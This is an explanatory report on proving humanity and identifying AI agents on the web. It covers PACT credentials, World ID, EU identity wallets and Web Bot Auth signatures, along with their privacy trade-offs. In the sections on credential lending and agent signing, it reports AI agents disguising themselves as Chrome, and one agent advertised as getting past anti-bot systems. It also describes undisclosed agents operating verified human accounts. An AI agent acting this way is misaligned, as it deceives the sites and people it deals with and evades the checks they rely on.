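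If sites shared moderators, Ana would need fewer endorsements, and an attacker would face one limit across many sites. Those moderators would also have more influence over who can use the web.

### Would a few companies control access?

Mozilla answers that each site chooses its moderator and each moderator chooses its anchors. A site could therefore adopt a new moderator without a dominant company's permission. Under the earlier Privacy Pass design, many parties that checked users would have had to agree on a shared issuer, and parties with strong checks had little reason to share one with parties with weak ones. PACT lets each party sign its own endorsements.

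Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that larger moderators would still have an advantage, since a moderator with more sites sees more of each visitor's behaviour and can do more to stop abuse. Cloudflare helped design PACT and already checks visitors for many websites, so it would probably start ahead. Mozilla warns that sites that know little about anchors may stick to cautious choices, which could create new gatekeepers. Its proposed remedy is the private scoring system, which doesn't exist yet.

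Browser makers would have some control too. To protect privacy, a browser could refuse an anchor's endorsements until enough people had them. A new VPN company with 200 subscribers might then have to grow before it could vouch for anyone, even though being able to vouch would help it attract subscribers.

### What happens to people with no accounts?

Some people have no account with a trusted anchor or don't want to log in to one. A moderator could give them a credential after they solved a CAPTCHA, created an account or logged in through another company. Mozilla says the system would then fall back to today's experience rather than lock them out. It could even improve on that experience, because someone who solved one puzzle could keep using the credential instead of solving another on each visit. A browser that deleted its credentials along with its cookies would lose that benefit.

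If PACT succeeded, using the web could become harder for people without credentials than it is today. Suppose a site gets visits from 1,000 people and 1,000 bots, and 900 of the people have credentials but none of the bots do. The visitors without credentials would be 100 people and 1,000 bots, so only about 9% of them would be human, compared with half of all visitors. The site would have more reason to make its puzzles harder for visitors without credentials or block them all.

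Schlesinger and colleagues recommend that browsers sometimes ignore requests for a credential when a site doesn't require one. Sites would then have to keep working for people who have none. This resembles the holdback Google suggested for Web Environment Integrity, and sites would have the same commercial reasons to resist it.

### Could PACT turn back into hardware attestation?

PACT doesn't require approved hardware. Someone could write their own browser, run it on any computer and get an endorsement by logging in to a VPN account, because the endorsement doesn't describe their software. PACT would pass Cloudflare's test for an open web if sites trusted enough anchors that issue endorsements this way.

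But a phone maker could also act as an anchor and endorse only approved devices. If a site's moderator trusted only phone makers, the site would exclude the same people as a direct hardware check. Issuer blinding would prevent the site from treating an Apple device differently from a Samsung one, but wouldn't help anyone whose device had no anchor on the list. CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) reports that earlier discussions among Google and Mozilla developers suggest they don't intend to exclude particular hardware or browsers. It warns that the tests used to issue tokens could still make tokens harder to get with some browsers.

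The designers rely on moderators choosing a wide range of anchors to reach more honest visitors. But the shared starting balance gives moderators a reason to choose fewer. If endorsements from phone makers were the most expensive to farm, a moderator that trusted only phone makers could offer its visitors the highest starting limit.

Government identity documents could also become anchors. MoLE includes an option for existing digital credentials such as mdocs, a format used for mobile driving licences. The browser would prove that a listed authority had issued the document, without revealing which authority or anything written in it. The issuer wouldn't have to take part in MoLE, so this option would be quick to introduce, but the issuer also couldn't control how many endorsements each person could get.

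### Sites could keep fingerprinting anyway

Mozilla argues that letting a small amount of information pass between sites can improve privacy overall if sites stop demanding logins and collecting fingerprints in return, but nothing in the design makes them stop. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a credential as one signal that a site can combine with others, and say that having one doesn't entitle a visitor to enter. They leave it to browsers and network services to hide IP addresses, device details and similar clues. For this reason, CBINEWS says the announcement's promise of reducing friction without sacrificing privacy is exaggerated.

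Sites that use fingerprints only to enforce limits would need them less. Advertisers would still want to follow people, and moderators would still need some evidence of abuse before cutting anyone's balance. Moderators could detect password guessing by counting failed logins during a visit. Other abuse is harder to recognise, and they might look for it with the same scripts that record how people type and move the mouse.

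## Can people prove they are human without revealing who they are?

People can prove online that they are a distinct human without giving their name, and two websites can't use these proofs to work out that they have the same visitor. World, a project that scans people's irises, had enrolled almost 18 million people by April 2026. The EU's digital identity wallets offer some of the same privacy, but an issuer and a website could still work together to trace a visit. Both systems show that a person enrolled at some point, but not who or what is using the credential now, so an AI agent may be able to present one as easily as the person who enrolled.

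### One credential per person, one pseudonym per site

A *personhood credential* lets its holder prove that they are a distinct human without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. First, an issuer may give each person only one credential and must limit the damage if it is stolen or transferred, for example by making credentials expire. Second, the holder must have a separate pseudonym at each site that nobody can trace to the holder or link to their other pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

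An issuer can check for repeat applicants by asking for an identity document, measuring part of the body, or relying on existing members to vouch for new ones. Vouching is the weakest of these checks, because someone with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials. An issuer that uses documents can record that it has accepted a passport number without recording which credential it gave in return.

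Suppose Ana and Ben both enrol with the same issuer. Each phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public keys to a list. When Ana joins a site, her phone proves that it holds the secret key that matches one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one. It then computes her pseudonym from that secret key and the site's name, and proves that it did so correctly.

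The arithmetic resembles the toy version of Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, using the same starting numbers and again taking remainders after dividing by 23. But there is no counter, so the power is just each person's secret and the result never changes.

| Site | Ana (secret 4) | Ben (secret 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket seller | 13^4 → 18 | 13^7 → 9 |
| Newspaper | 6^4 → 8 | 6^7 → 3 |

If Ana tries to open a second account with the ticket seller, her phone can only produce 18 again, and the seller refuses. The newspaper knows her as 8. With numbers of realistic size, the two companies can't tell that 18 and 8 belong to the same person.

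The pseudonym links everything Ana does at one site, and she can't abandon an embarrassing account and start over. A site can reduce this problem by allowing, say, three unconnected accounts per person. Adler and colleagues leave open whether people should have a right to several verified pseudonyms.

They also want several issuers, so that nobody has to trust a particular one. In practice, the limit then rises from one per person to a few, which still stops someone from opening thousands of accounts.

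### How World ID enrols people

World, formerly Worldcoin, issues a credential called World ID. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded Tools for Humanity, which developed World ID. Adler and two co-authors also worked at OpenAI, although their paper does not endorse any particular system.

To enrol, Ana has to visit an Orb, a scanner about the size of a beach ball. Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) and descriptions of the matching system give these steps:

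1. The Orb photographs her face and eyes and turns the iris images into an iris code. Annett, Keagle and Giordano put its length at 12,800 digits.
2. Software splits the code into fragments, each meaningless by itself, and sends them to separate organisations.
3. The organisations jointly compare her code with everyone else's without putting any code back together. If none is too similar, she gets a World ID.
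4. The Orb signs and encrypts her images and code, sends them to her phone and deletes its own copy.

Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) lists the technology company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley among the outside participants. The system can make up to 50 million comparisons a second, so it could check a newcomer against 18 million people in less than half a second.

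Accuracy is harder to achieve than speed. If the chance of wrongly matching two different people is *f*, the chance that a newcomer is wrongly matched to one of the *N* people already enrolled is about *N* × *f*. To reject fewer than one honest newcomer in 1,000, World would need *f* below one in 18 billion with 18 million members, and below one in a trillion with a billion members.

| Who | What they hold after Ana enrols |
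|---|---|
| Ana's phone | Her encrypted images, iris code and secret keys |
| The organisations that compare codes | Fragments of her iris code |
| World's public registry | A record of the keys that can act for her |
| A site she joins | A pseudonym for that site |

Splitting the codes protects Ana only if the organisations don't pool their fragments. Worldcoin used to keep whole iris codes, and said it deleted them when it moved to the split system, according to The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to set 'new standard' in data protection*. Critics had objected that a code unique to one person is itself sensitive. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* cites Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, who asked whether a code might reveal someone's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. People also can't replace their irises if their iris data leaks, as The Conversation points out.

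World has grown slowly. It set out in 2023 to verify a billion people and had reached less than 2% of that goal by April 2026, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома. Стартап Сема Альтмана зі сканування райдужки ока скорочує працівників* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Tools for Humanity began laying off staff that June, after losing its heads of information security and of legal affairs and privacy. Snow (2026) writes in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that at least ten countries have banned or investigated World over privacy and data concerns. Adler and colleagues note that some governments later lifted their restrictions.

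### How World computes a pseudonym

World calls its pseudonyms *nullifiers*. According to World's code documentation, each one depends on the user, the site and an action. The ticket seller could name the action "presale, 14 May" and refuse anyone whose nullifier was already used for that sale. Ana would get a different nullifier for the next sale, so the seller couldn't use nullifiers to link her purchases.

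A site that wants to recognise returning users can start a session instead. According to the documentation, session nullifiers don't guarantee uniqueness, so a site that checks only those can't be sure that two users are different people.

World computes nullifiers, which act as pseudonyms, with help from a group of servers. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a forum post about a similar system for ordinary web accounts, explains that a single server holding the whole key could compute the pseudonym for every known account and look for a match. Splitting the key among several servers prevents this unless enough of them collude. But the servers take part whenever a phone needs a new nullifier, so the timing of requests could reveal something about the user.

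Showing a World ID also narrows down who Ana is, as any rare token would. About one person in 460 has one, so showing it reveals nearly nine bits of information about her identity.

### Can identity wallets do the same?

Governments have already checked many people's identities, so Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on existing documents. The largest test is in the EU, where every member state must introduce a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026 (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026). The law requires the wallet to support unlinkability and *selective disclosure*, which means showing one fact from a document without the others.

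Selective disclosure works by hashing each fact separately. Suppose Ana's document contains her name, date of birth, address and country. The issuer adds a different random number, called a salt, to each fact, then hashes the results and signs the list of hashes. To prove her country, Ana's wallet sends the country, its salt and the signed list. The site hashes the country with its salt and checks that the result is in the list. It can't work out her date of birth from the remaining hashes. If the issuer hadn't added salts, the site could hash each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and look for a match.

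However, the list and its signature are the same every time, which makes them a unique identifier. The EU design therefore gives each wallet a batch of one-time copies with different keys and signatures, so two sites can't match Ana by comparing the copies she showed them. The Hasso Plattner Institute, a German computing institute, notes that this method is resource-intensive. If ten million people each used 20 copies a day, issuers would have to sign 200 million copies a day.

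Batches also don't hide Ana from the issuer, which signed every copy and can recognise any that a site passes on. The cryptographer Lehmann concluded in a presentation that the wallet doesn't provide the unlinkability that EU law requires. An anonymous credential would provide it, because Ana's wallet would never show the signature itself.

| What the wallet shows | Can two sites match Ana? | Can the issuer and a site match her? | Can a site spot her second account? |
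|---|---|---|---|
| The same signed list each time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new one-time copy each time | Not from the copies | Yes | Not unless she reveals something unique |
| A proof from an anonymous credential, with a site pseudonym | No | No | Yes |

The last column matters for personhood because a wallet with 50 one-time copies could prove 50 times that a citizen was present, and a site with no other information couldn't tell whether the proofs came from 50 citizens or one. To enforce one account each, the site would have to require something like a national identity number, which would make people trackable again.

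EDPS (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists linking as a risk of wallets and argues for anonymous credentials. Civil society groups have also raised the problem. In March 2026, ten organisations led by European Digital Rights told the European Commission that its draft rules weakened the protections against tracking, according to GDPR Local's *EU Digital Identity Wallet*. Abellán Álvarez found further risks in the wallet's data formats and in the statement used to verify the wallet app. The wallet framework has since reached version 3.0 and is likely to change only slightly from now on, according to Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0*.

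Speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid the more private method. In September 2026, World released ProveKit, a toolkit that can prove some facts from a chip-enabled document without revealing the rest. The Block (2026) reports that a proof takes seconds on a typical phone and less than 30 seconds on a cheap one.

### The person who enrolled may not be there

Suppose a concert presale allows each person one account and four tickets. Ana enrols for a credential, joins the sale and leaves an agent to buy her tickets. The seller sees a valid proof but can't tell that an agent is using the account. This does the seller little harm, because she still gets only four tickets. On a dating site, the same arrangement would deceive everyone the agent talked to. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a site may struggle to notice an agent that takes over after sign-up, and suggest looking for signs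 such as activity at all hours. That brings back the behavioural monitoring that many users of the credential want to avoid.

Suppose Ben doesn't want to go to the concert, and a reseller pays him $10 to use his credential. With 250 people like Ben, the reseller can buy 1,000 tickets for an extra $2.50 each, which the resale markup on a popular concert would easily cover. The reseller has to recruit all 250 people, and each can sell their place in this presale only once. As with farmed device tokens, the need to recruit people deters bulk password guessing much more than ticket resale.

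Unlinkability makes it harder to catch people who lend their credentials across many sites. Ben could rent out his credential at 100 websites, and each would see one ordinary new member. A ban at one site wouldn't alert the other 99.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a site lets people verify any number of accounts. Workers would pass the check and hand each account to a bot, much as CAPTCHA farms do now. If each person can verify only one account, they have more to lose by selling it, because they can't easily replace their only credential. The paper gives no measured rate of lending, resale or fraudulent enrolment. The closest figure it cites is an estimate that the underground market for registering ordinary online accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022.

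### Agents that openly act for a verified person

Ana could instead tell the seller that an agent is acting for her. World launched AgentKit for this purpose in March 2026. Snow explains that a person can register one or more agents under a World ID, and that each agent can then prove to a compatible site that a unique human is behind it, without revealing who. If Ana sent 1,000 agents to the presale, the seller could count them as one person and sell them four tickets in total.

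AgentKit also works with x402, a system agents use to pay websites. A World Foundation engineer told DL News that payments alone can't make access to scarce goods fair, because whoever can pay for the most agents can take everything. Snow gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where 1.6 million agents registered within days and nobody knew how many people were behind them.

The agent's proof shows that somebody authorised the agent, but not that Ana approved this purchase or that the agent is following her instructions. If the agent misbehaves, the site can suspend the person behind it and so stop them from sending another, but it still wouldn't know whom to sue. Adler and colleagues accept that some transactions will need the person's identity. UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?* describes a planned product from the identity company Okta that ties an agent's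 actions to a specific person.

An agent label makes a visitor less anonymous, and adding a World ID proof reduces anonymity further. At Packer's rate of one agent per 500 visitors, and if agent use and World ID are independent, only one visitor in 230,000 would be an agent backed by a World ID. Knowing that a visitor is one of these agents would therefore provide almost 18 bits of identifying information. The true figure is probably lower, because people who use agents may be more likely than others to sign up for World ID, but on a small site Ana's agent might still be the only one with a World ID that day.

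### Keeping credentials with their owners

Sites and issuers can make lending harder, but each method has a gap.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What still gets through | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh face check | Use of a credential while its owner is away | An agent that takes over afterwards, or an owner paid to show their face | The owner has to use a camera, and the site learns when they were present |
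| Binding the credential to a device | Copying it to a buyer's computer | An agent on the owner's device, or a lent phone | Sites may want proof of the phone's make and software |
| Expiry | A permanent sale | Short-term lending | The owner has to deal with the issuer more often |
| A limit per person | Heavy use of one credential | Many lenders who each stay within the limit | The site keeps a count for each pseudonym |

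World already offers face checks. According to World DAO's copy of its white paper, the phone keeps the data from the Orb so the owner can later show they are the person who enrolled. World's Deep Face feature uses a similar check in Zoom calls, and Biometric Update quotes a World product manager calling it "real-time proof of presence". In October, Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World was bringing such checks to banks.

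A check that runs on the owner's phone doesn't have to send the site a picture, but the site then has to trust the phone. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can produce convincing faces for remote identity checks. A site might therefore also require device attestation, which would exclude some users.

World has moved away from tying credentials to one device. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that the April 2026 version lets people use one World ID on several phones and tablets. This helps people who change phones, but someone selling their World ID might also be able to add the buyer's device.

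Per-person limits are the option least invasive of privacy for a ticket seller, which doesn't need to know who is at the keyboard. They don't help the dating site, where even one undisclosed agent is a problem. That site has to ask for a face check during conversations or accept that software will be operating some of its verified accounts.

### Exclusion, coercion and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use for online transactions. Systems that require such ID would risk excluding these people, but the estimates don't measure how many people any system has actually turned away. Iris scans could include many people without ID, since nearly everyone has an iris, but only if they can travel to an Orb and are willing to use it.

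Adler and colleagues reply that sites can accept several issuers and require credentials only for optional features. Accepting more issuers usually lets each attacker open more accounts, but not always. For example, accepting credentials from two governments that each enrol only their own residents would widen access without giving most people a second credential.

A government could also deny credentials to dissidents or keep the scanners out of the country. Snow writes that World's early growth relied heavily on offering people in poorer countries cryptocurrency for their biometric data. Someone who needs the money can't easily refuse. Unlinkable pseudonyms protect people if a government seizes a site's records, but not if an employer or partner stands over them and demands their phone. A face check would still pass, because the phone's owner is there.

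An issuer could cheat by creating credentials for people who don't exist. Because nobody can trace a credential to a person, the fakes would be hard to find. According to World DAO, the Orb is the component of World's system that everyone has to trust. Tools for Humanity has published designs for it, but they don't prove that a particular Orb was built that way. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and suggest that a body with many kinds of members, like the one that coordinates internet domain names, could oversee issuers.

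Replacing a lost credential is difficult when the issuer kept no link between it and its owner. If Ana loses her phone, the issuer can't tell which credential to cancel. It can refuse to help, or give her a second credential and risk that she still has the first. Short expiry dates limit the damage, because a person who lied about losing a 30-day credential would have two for at most 30 days. The new credential also creates new pseudonyms, so Ana would lose her accounts, and a banned user could return under a new one. According to Coinlive, World now keeps a lasting record for each person and lets them change the keys attached to it, with an optional recovery agent. A person can then keep their pseudonyms after losing a phone, but the recovery agent could take over the account or hand it to a buyer.

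Once many people hold credentials, sites may start asking for them where they aren't needed. Adler and colleagues expect posts from people who don't verify to be discounted. They also predict that if every agent with a respectable owner can prove it has one, the rest will look as if they have something to hide. They want governments to encourage credentials mainly as a replacement for identity checks, which would reduce what sites learn. But a forum that currently asks for nothing would learn more by requiring the same credential. Snow reports that OpenAI was considering a social network that kept bots out, possibly by requiring a scan from an Orb or Apple's Face ID.

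## Can AI agents identify themselves without exposing their users?

A cloud agent can show a website which company runs it without showing which customer it is working for, because the company can sign every customer's requests with the same key. This is harder for agents that run on a user's own computer, because a shared key stored there is easy to steal, and a key unique to the user could let websites recognize them. Signing is also voluntary, and many sites block agents that identify themselves but admit the same software when it identifies itself as Chrome.

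### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth lets operators of bots and agents sign their web requests so that sites can verify who sent them. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. For example, if Ana asks a cloud agent to find her a concert ticket, the agent's operator can sign the agent's requests so that ticket sites can verify that they came from that operator.

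1. The agent's operator has already created a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests the ticket seller's page, it lists the seller's domain name, the address of the operator's public keys, the current time and an expiry time. It signs this list with the private key and puts the signature in the request's headers.
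3. The seller fetches the operator's public keys and keeps a copy for later requests. A company that handles the seller's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this instead.
4. The seller rebuilds the list from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If someone has changed the domain or the expiry time, the check fails.

The signature can use the same RSA arithmetic as a Private Access Token, but it needs no blinding because the operator signs its own request.

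A signature must cover the site's domain but doesn't have to cover the particular page. Anyone who copied a signature that covered only the domain could reuse it for any page on that site until it expired, so Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. In August 2025, the software developer Willison inspected a signed request from ChatGPT's agent. Its signature also covered the page's path and expired after an hour.

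A valid signature proves only that someone with the operator's private key signed the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't show that the agent is harmless or has permission to do what it is doing. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that the signature also doesn't show that the visitor is an AI agent, because an ordinary script could use the same key.

*Proof-of-Agentness* also tested a challenge that a site could use to check whether a language model was taking part. The visitor reads a long, randomly generated story and answers a question about it. Eight models got 96.5% of the answers right, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the units of text that models process). The challenge wouldn't reveal the operator or the user, but a scripted bot could use a model to answer the question and then continue without it.

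### Who signs, and what sites do about it

Web Bot Auth isn't a finished standard. IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced a working group for it that October, with plans to submit the main specifications for approval by April 2026. The group's first official draft is dated 1 September 2026. The group's charter excludes identifying an agent's user and detecting bots that don't sign their requests.

Several large companies already sign requests. In April 2026, Cloudflare named OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS and itself among them. Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

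*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves as Chrome and used home or local internet connections. The developer of Browser Use advertised that the agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

A site owner still has to decide what to do with a signed request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the security services Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN check the signatures automatically, but site owners who want to let the agent in should change a setting. Sites hosted by Vercel don't need to change anything. A site can also check signatures itself, as the ticket seller SeatGeek does for ChatGPT's agent.

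The security service may also give the site information about the agent. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator and labels the agent's access "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. The site's owner can therefore tell that OpenAI sent the request but that a user may have chosen the task.

### One operator, a million users

How much a signature reveals about a user depends on how many people share the key. Suppose an operator has a million users, including Ana. Her agent reads a newspaper's site and visits a pharmacy's site on Monday, then returns to the pharmacy's site on Friday for a different task. The letters in the table stand for the keys the two sites would see.

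| Who gets a key | Newspaper, Monday | Pharmacy, Monday | Pharmacy, Friday | What the keys link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users share one | K | K | K | Nothing |
| Each user | A | A | A | All three visits |
| Each user at each site | B | C | C | The two pharmacy visits |
| Each task | D | E | F | Nothing here, because each visit is a separate task |

With the shared key, Ana's anonymity set contains a million users. Singling her out would take about 20 bits of information, and the key provides none.

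A permanent key unique to her provides all 20. If she gives the pharmacy her name once, the pharmacy and the newspaper can compare records and link her name to everything her agent has read. Deleting cookies wouldn't help, because the agent would sign with the same key the next day.

A separate key for each task is almost as private as the shared key. Sites can link only the requests within one task, although if an agent compares prices at five pharmacies as one task, they could link those five visits.

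Individual keys are also difficult to publish. An entry in the format Meunier and Major use is about 180 bytes, so a list of a million keys would be about 180 megabytes. If a million users each ran three tasks a day, with a new key for each task, the operator would have to publish more than 500 megabytes of keys daily. Meunier and Major advise sites to reject oversized lists, since an attacker could use one to overload a site. The operator could instead give each user's key a separate web address, but the address would identify the user just as well as the key does.

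OpenAI appears to use a shared key. The request that Willison inspected contains the same key identifier as SeatGeek's code for checking requests from ChatGPT's agent.

Sharing a key makes it harder for a site to deal with one abusive user. If Ben uses the same operator's agent to attack the pharmacy, the pharmacy can block all of the operator's million users, or it can send the operator the times and pages of the attack and ask it to find the account. The operator could then suspend Ben without naming him to the pharmacy. Users can be held accountable this way while staying anonymous to sites, but only if the operator investigates complaints.

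The anonymity set of a million also accounts only for what the key reveals. If ten of the operator's users visit a small forum on a given day, the forum can narrow Ana's identity to one of those ten. It can identify her outright if her agent logs in to her account.

### What the operator sees

A cloud agent can hide its user from websites much as a VPN does. When Ana uses one, a site receives the operator's IP address and the fingerprint of one of the operator's machines instead of her home IP address and her laptop's settings.

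But the operator learns much more than a VPN provider would. An encrypted connection prevents a VPN provider from reading the pages a customer visits. An agent's operator runs the browser, so it can read the pages the agent visits, Ana's instructions, and anything the agent types. It usually also has her account and payment details. Even if every site saw only the shared key, the operator could still compile a detailed record of what she asked the agent to do.

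A local agent doesn't necessarily avoid this. Its requests go directly from Ana's computer to the site, but if the language model runs on the operator's servers, the agent has to send those servers each page the model needs to read. To keep the operator from seeing any of this, the model would have to run on Ana's own computer and the agent would have to send nothing back to the operator.

### Why local agents are harder to cover

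A cloud agent's operator can keep its private key on its own servers, but a local agent has to sign requests that leave from the user's computer. The operator could do this in several ways:

- **Put the shared key in the software.** Anyone who installed the agent could extract the key and sign other requests in the operator's name.
- **Give each installation its own key.** A thief could then impersonate only one user, but the key would link all of that user's visits.
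- **Sign each request on the operator's servers.** The shared key would stay secret, but the operator would learn which sites the user's agent visited, even if the model ran on the user's computer.
- **Issue blind-signed tokens in advance.** Sites would learn only that the agent belonged to one of the operator's customers, and the operator wouldn't learn where the agent used its tokens. This is close to the way an operator would vouch for its customers in PACT, and Web Bot Auth doesn't include it.

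Meunier and Major recommend that each automated client have its own key, so that sites can tell who sent a request. They also warn that a key tied to one person exposes personal information and makes tracking possible. An agent that works for only one person can't both have its own key and avoid this risk. In one of their examples, Alice's agent signs from an address on her personal domain, which would identify her at every site it visited.

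Even an ideal signature wouldn't give a local agent's user an anonymity set of a million. The request still comes from her home IP address, which she may share with only three other people, and from a browser that exposes her fonts and screen size. The signature also reveals that she uses a particular company's agent.

The agent and its owner may also take turns in the same browser. Suppose Ana's agent finds a ticket and she takes over to choose the seat. If the browser signs only the agent's requests, the seller can see when she took over. If it signs everything, it labels her own clicks as an agent's.

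### Tying an agent to a responsible person

An operator's signature may not be enough when an agent spends money or makes a binding agreement, because the site may want to know who authorised the agent. Several proposals would attach more information to each agent.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could use the ID to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), which is related to Web Bot Auth, would let operators publish some similar details, including an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The card describes the agent as a whole, so it needn't reveal anything about an individual session or user.

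In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want agents to show whom they act for. They add a delegation token to the protocols behind "Log in with" buttons. The token links the user's identity to the agent and states what the agent may do. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a similar token that would let an agent use its owner's existing subscriptions, and says this wouldn't expose the owner's identity. But if the token always led back to the same subscription, a newspaper could record everything a subscriber's agent read.

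Card networks have designed credentials for agents that shop. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, also uses signed web requests. The agent can tell the seller that it intends to buy something, whether the customer already has an account there, and how the customer will pay. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent a token that replaces the card number, so a leak of the seller's records doesn't expose the card number.

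An anonymous credential could replace part of what each system tells the site.

| System | What the site may receive | What an anonymous credential could prove instead |
|---|---|---|
| ID for an AI system | An identifier for the session and details about the system | The system has a particular safety certificate |
| Delegation token | The user's identity, the agent's identity and its permissions | Some customer has allowed this agent to spend up to $200 |
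| Subscription token | A link to an existing account | The agent's owner has a current subscription |
| Card network credential | A payment token and signs of an existing customer | An approved agent is acting within its owner's spending limit |

The payment is harder to make anonymous. The bank has to know which account to charge, and the seller may need a name for a refund or an address for delivery. Card payments also rely on records that let banks reverse fraudulent purchases.

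Ana doesn't need to reveal all this while her agent is only browsing. If it compares tickets at ten sellers and buys from one, only that seller needs her payment details. If the agent's credential revealed on arrival whether she was an existing customer, the other nine would get information they didn't need.

Anonymous proofs also don't establish who pays for a mistake. If Ana's agent buys 100 tickets instead of one, proof that somebody authorised the agent won't help the seller recover its losses. The operator could agree to cover such losses and settle with Ana privately. Otherwise, the seller would need a way to identify her if there were a dispute.

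### Can the operator stay anonymous too?

Some engineers think that even naming the operator gives sites too much power over bots. Minutes of a November IETF meeting (IETF, 2025) give the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could block it or show it different prices. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) reports anecdotal evidence that sites already hide commercially sensitive information, such as prices, from bots.

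Nottingham also points out that not every site needs to know who a bot belongs to. A site can limit a bot's requests, or check whether it has paid for access or holds a certificate, without that information. But if the site wants to admit only bots on a list, it needs something tied to the operator.

In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system for sites that don't need to know a bot's name. It uses the same design as PACT. An anchor checks each bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company or charging it $100, and gives the bot an anonymous credential. If 500 bots register with the same anchor, a site learns only that its visitor is one of the 500. The site can limit each bot's requests, but it can't block a particular bot or keep a record of its behaviour.

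Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that bots could get around the limits by working together. Suppose each bot may make 100 requests a day at each site, Alice's bot visits only a newspaper, and Ben's visits only a pharmacy. If the bots share their unused allowances, each can make 200 requests a day at the site it visits.

The system would stop a shop from singling out Consumer Reports' bot, but the shop could still show bots different prices if the anchor vouched only for bots. To check the prices people see, the bot would need an anchor that also vouched for people, or it would have to visit without a credential.

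The Web Bot Auth group hasn't adopted this approach, but the IETF (2026) agenda for a July meeting gave it 40 minutes, as much time as the draft on signatures. Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as early work that has had no significant security analysis.

### Does honesty get an agent blocked?

An agent that gives its name without proving it loses access to many popular sites. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested 4,705 of them in October 2026 by sending pairs of requests that differed only in the browser name. When requests used the name of OpenAI's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, 21% of the sites refused them and another 5% returned a different page. Only 5.7% refused requests under the name of an unknown research bot, and 0.5% refused those under Firefox's.

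Lying about the software's identity usually worked better. Chen and colleagues compared their requests with those of a full Chrome browser on a smaller group of sites, and found that 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same software called itself Chrome. An honest operator also can't easily avoid the sites that would refuse it, because 88% of the refusals triggered by the names of AI page fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt file didn't disallow those fetchers.

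Proving the fetcher's identity greatly improved its access. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real page fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it retrieved 77% of them. The sites blocked only 2%, and the fetcher skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Most of the earlier refusals were apparently aimed at impostors rather than at Anthropic.

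The test doesn't show that a Web Bot Auth signature would work equally well, because sites could recognise the fetcher by its IP address, which is on a list that Anthropic publishes. The fetcher also only read pages, and site operators may be more cautious about an agent that logs in or buys something. But a signature could help small operators, who often rent servers whose addresses they don't control and so currently lack a way to prove their identity.

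An agent that identifies itself also lets the site show it different or hostile content. Chen and colleagues found one major news publisher that added a bank's sponsored text to the pages it sent to AI agents but not to the pages it sent to people.

A site learns very little from signatures about the visitors who don't sign. Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors, of whom 200 are agents (Packer's rate of one in 500), and half of the agents sign. That leaves 100 agents among the 99,900 unsigned visitors, so the chance that an unsigned visitor is an agent is 0.1%, compared with 0.2% for all visitors. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature shows neither that a visitor is human nor that it is hiding something. The site would still have to rely on fingerprints and behaviour to find the remaining agents.

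### What would make signing worthwhile?

The most direct incentive to sign would be better access than unsigned agents get. OpenAI already encourages its partner sites to let verified ChatGPT traffic sign in and check out. A few companies could make this common, because Cloudflare and Akamai handled 49% of the sites in Chen and colleagues' test but accounted for 75% of the refusals. If both admitted signed agents by default, operators would have much less reason to disguise their agents as Chrome.

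Such a default could also give large operators an advantage. At the November IETF meeting, one participant warned that Web Bot Auth might do little more than create a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Anyone can publish a key for almost nothing, but a new operator's key has no reputation, and a site that admits only companies it recognises will refuse that operator. Anonymous credentials would help, because a new operator that met an anchor's conditions would look the same as an established one.

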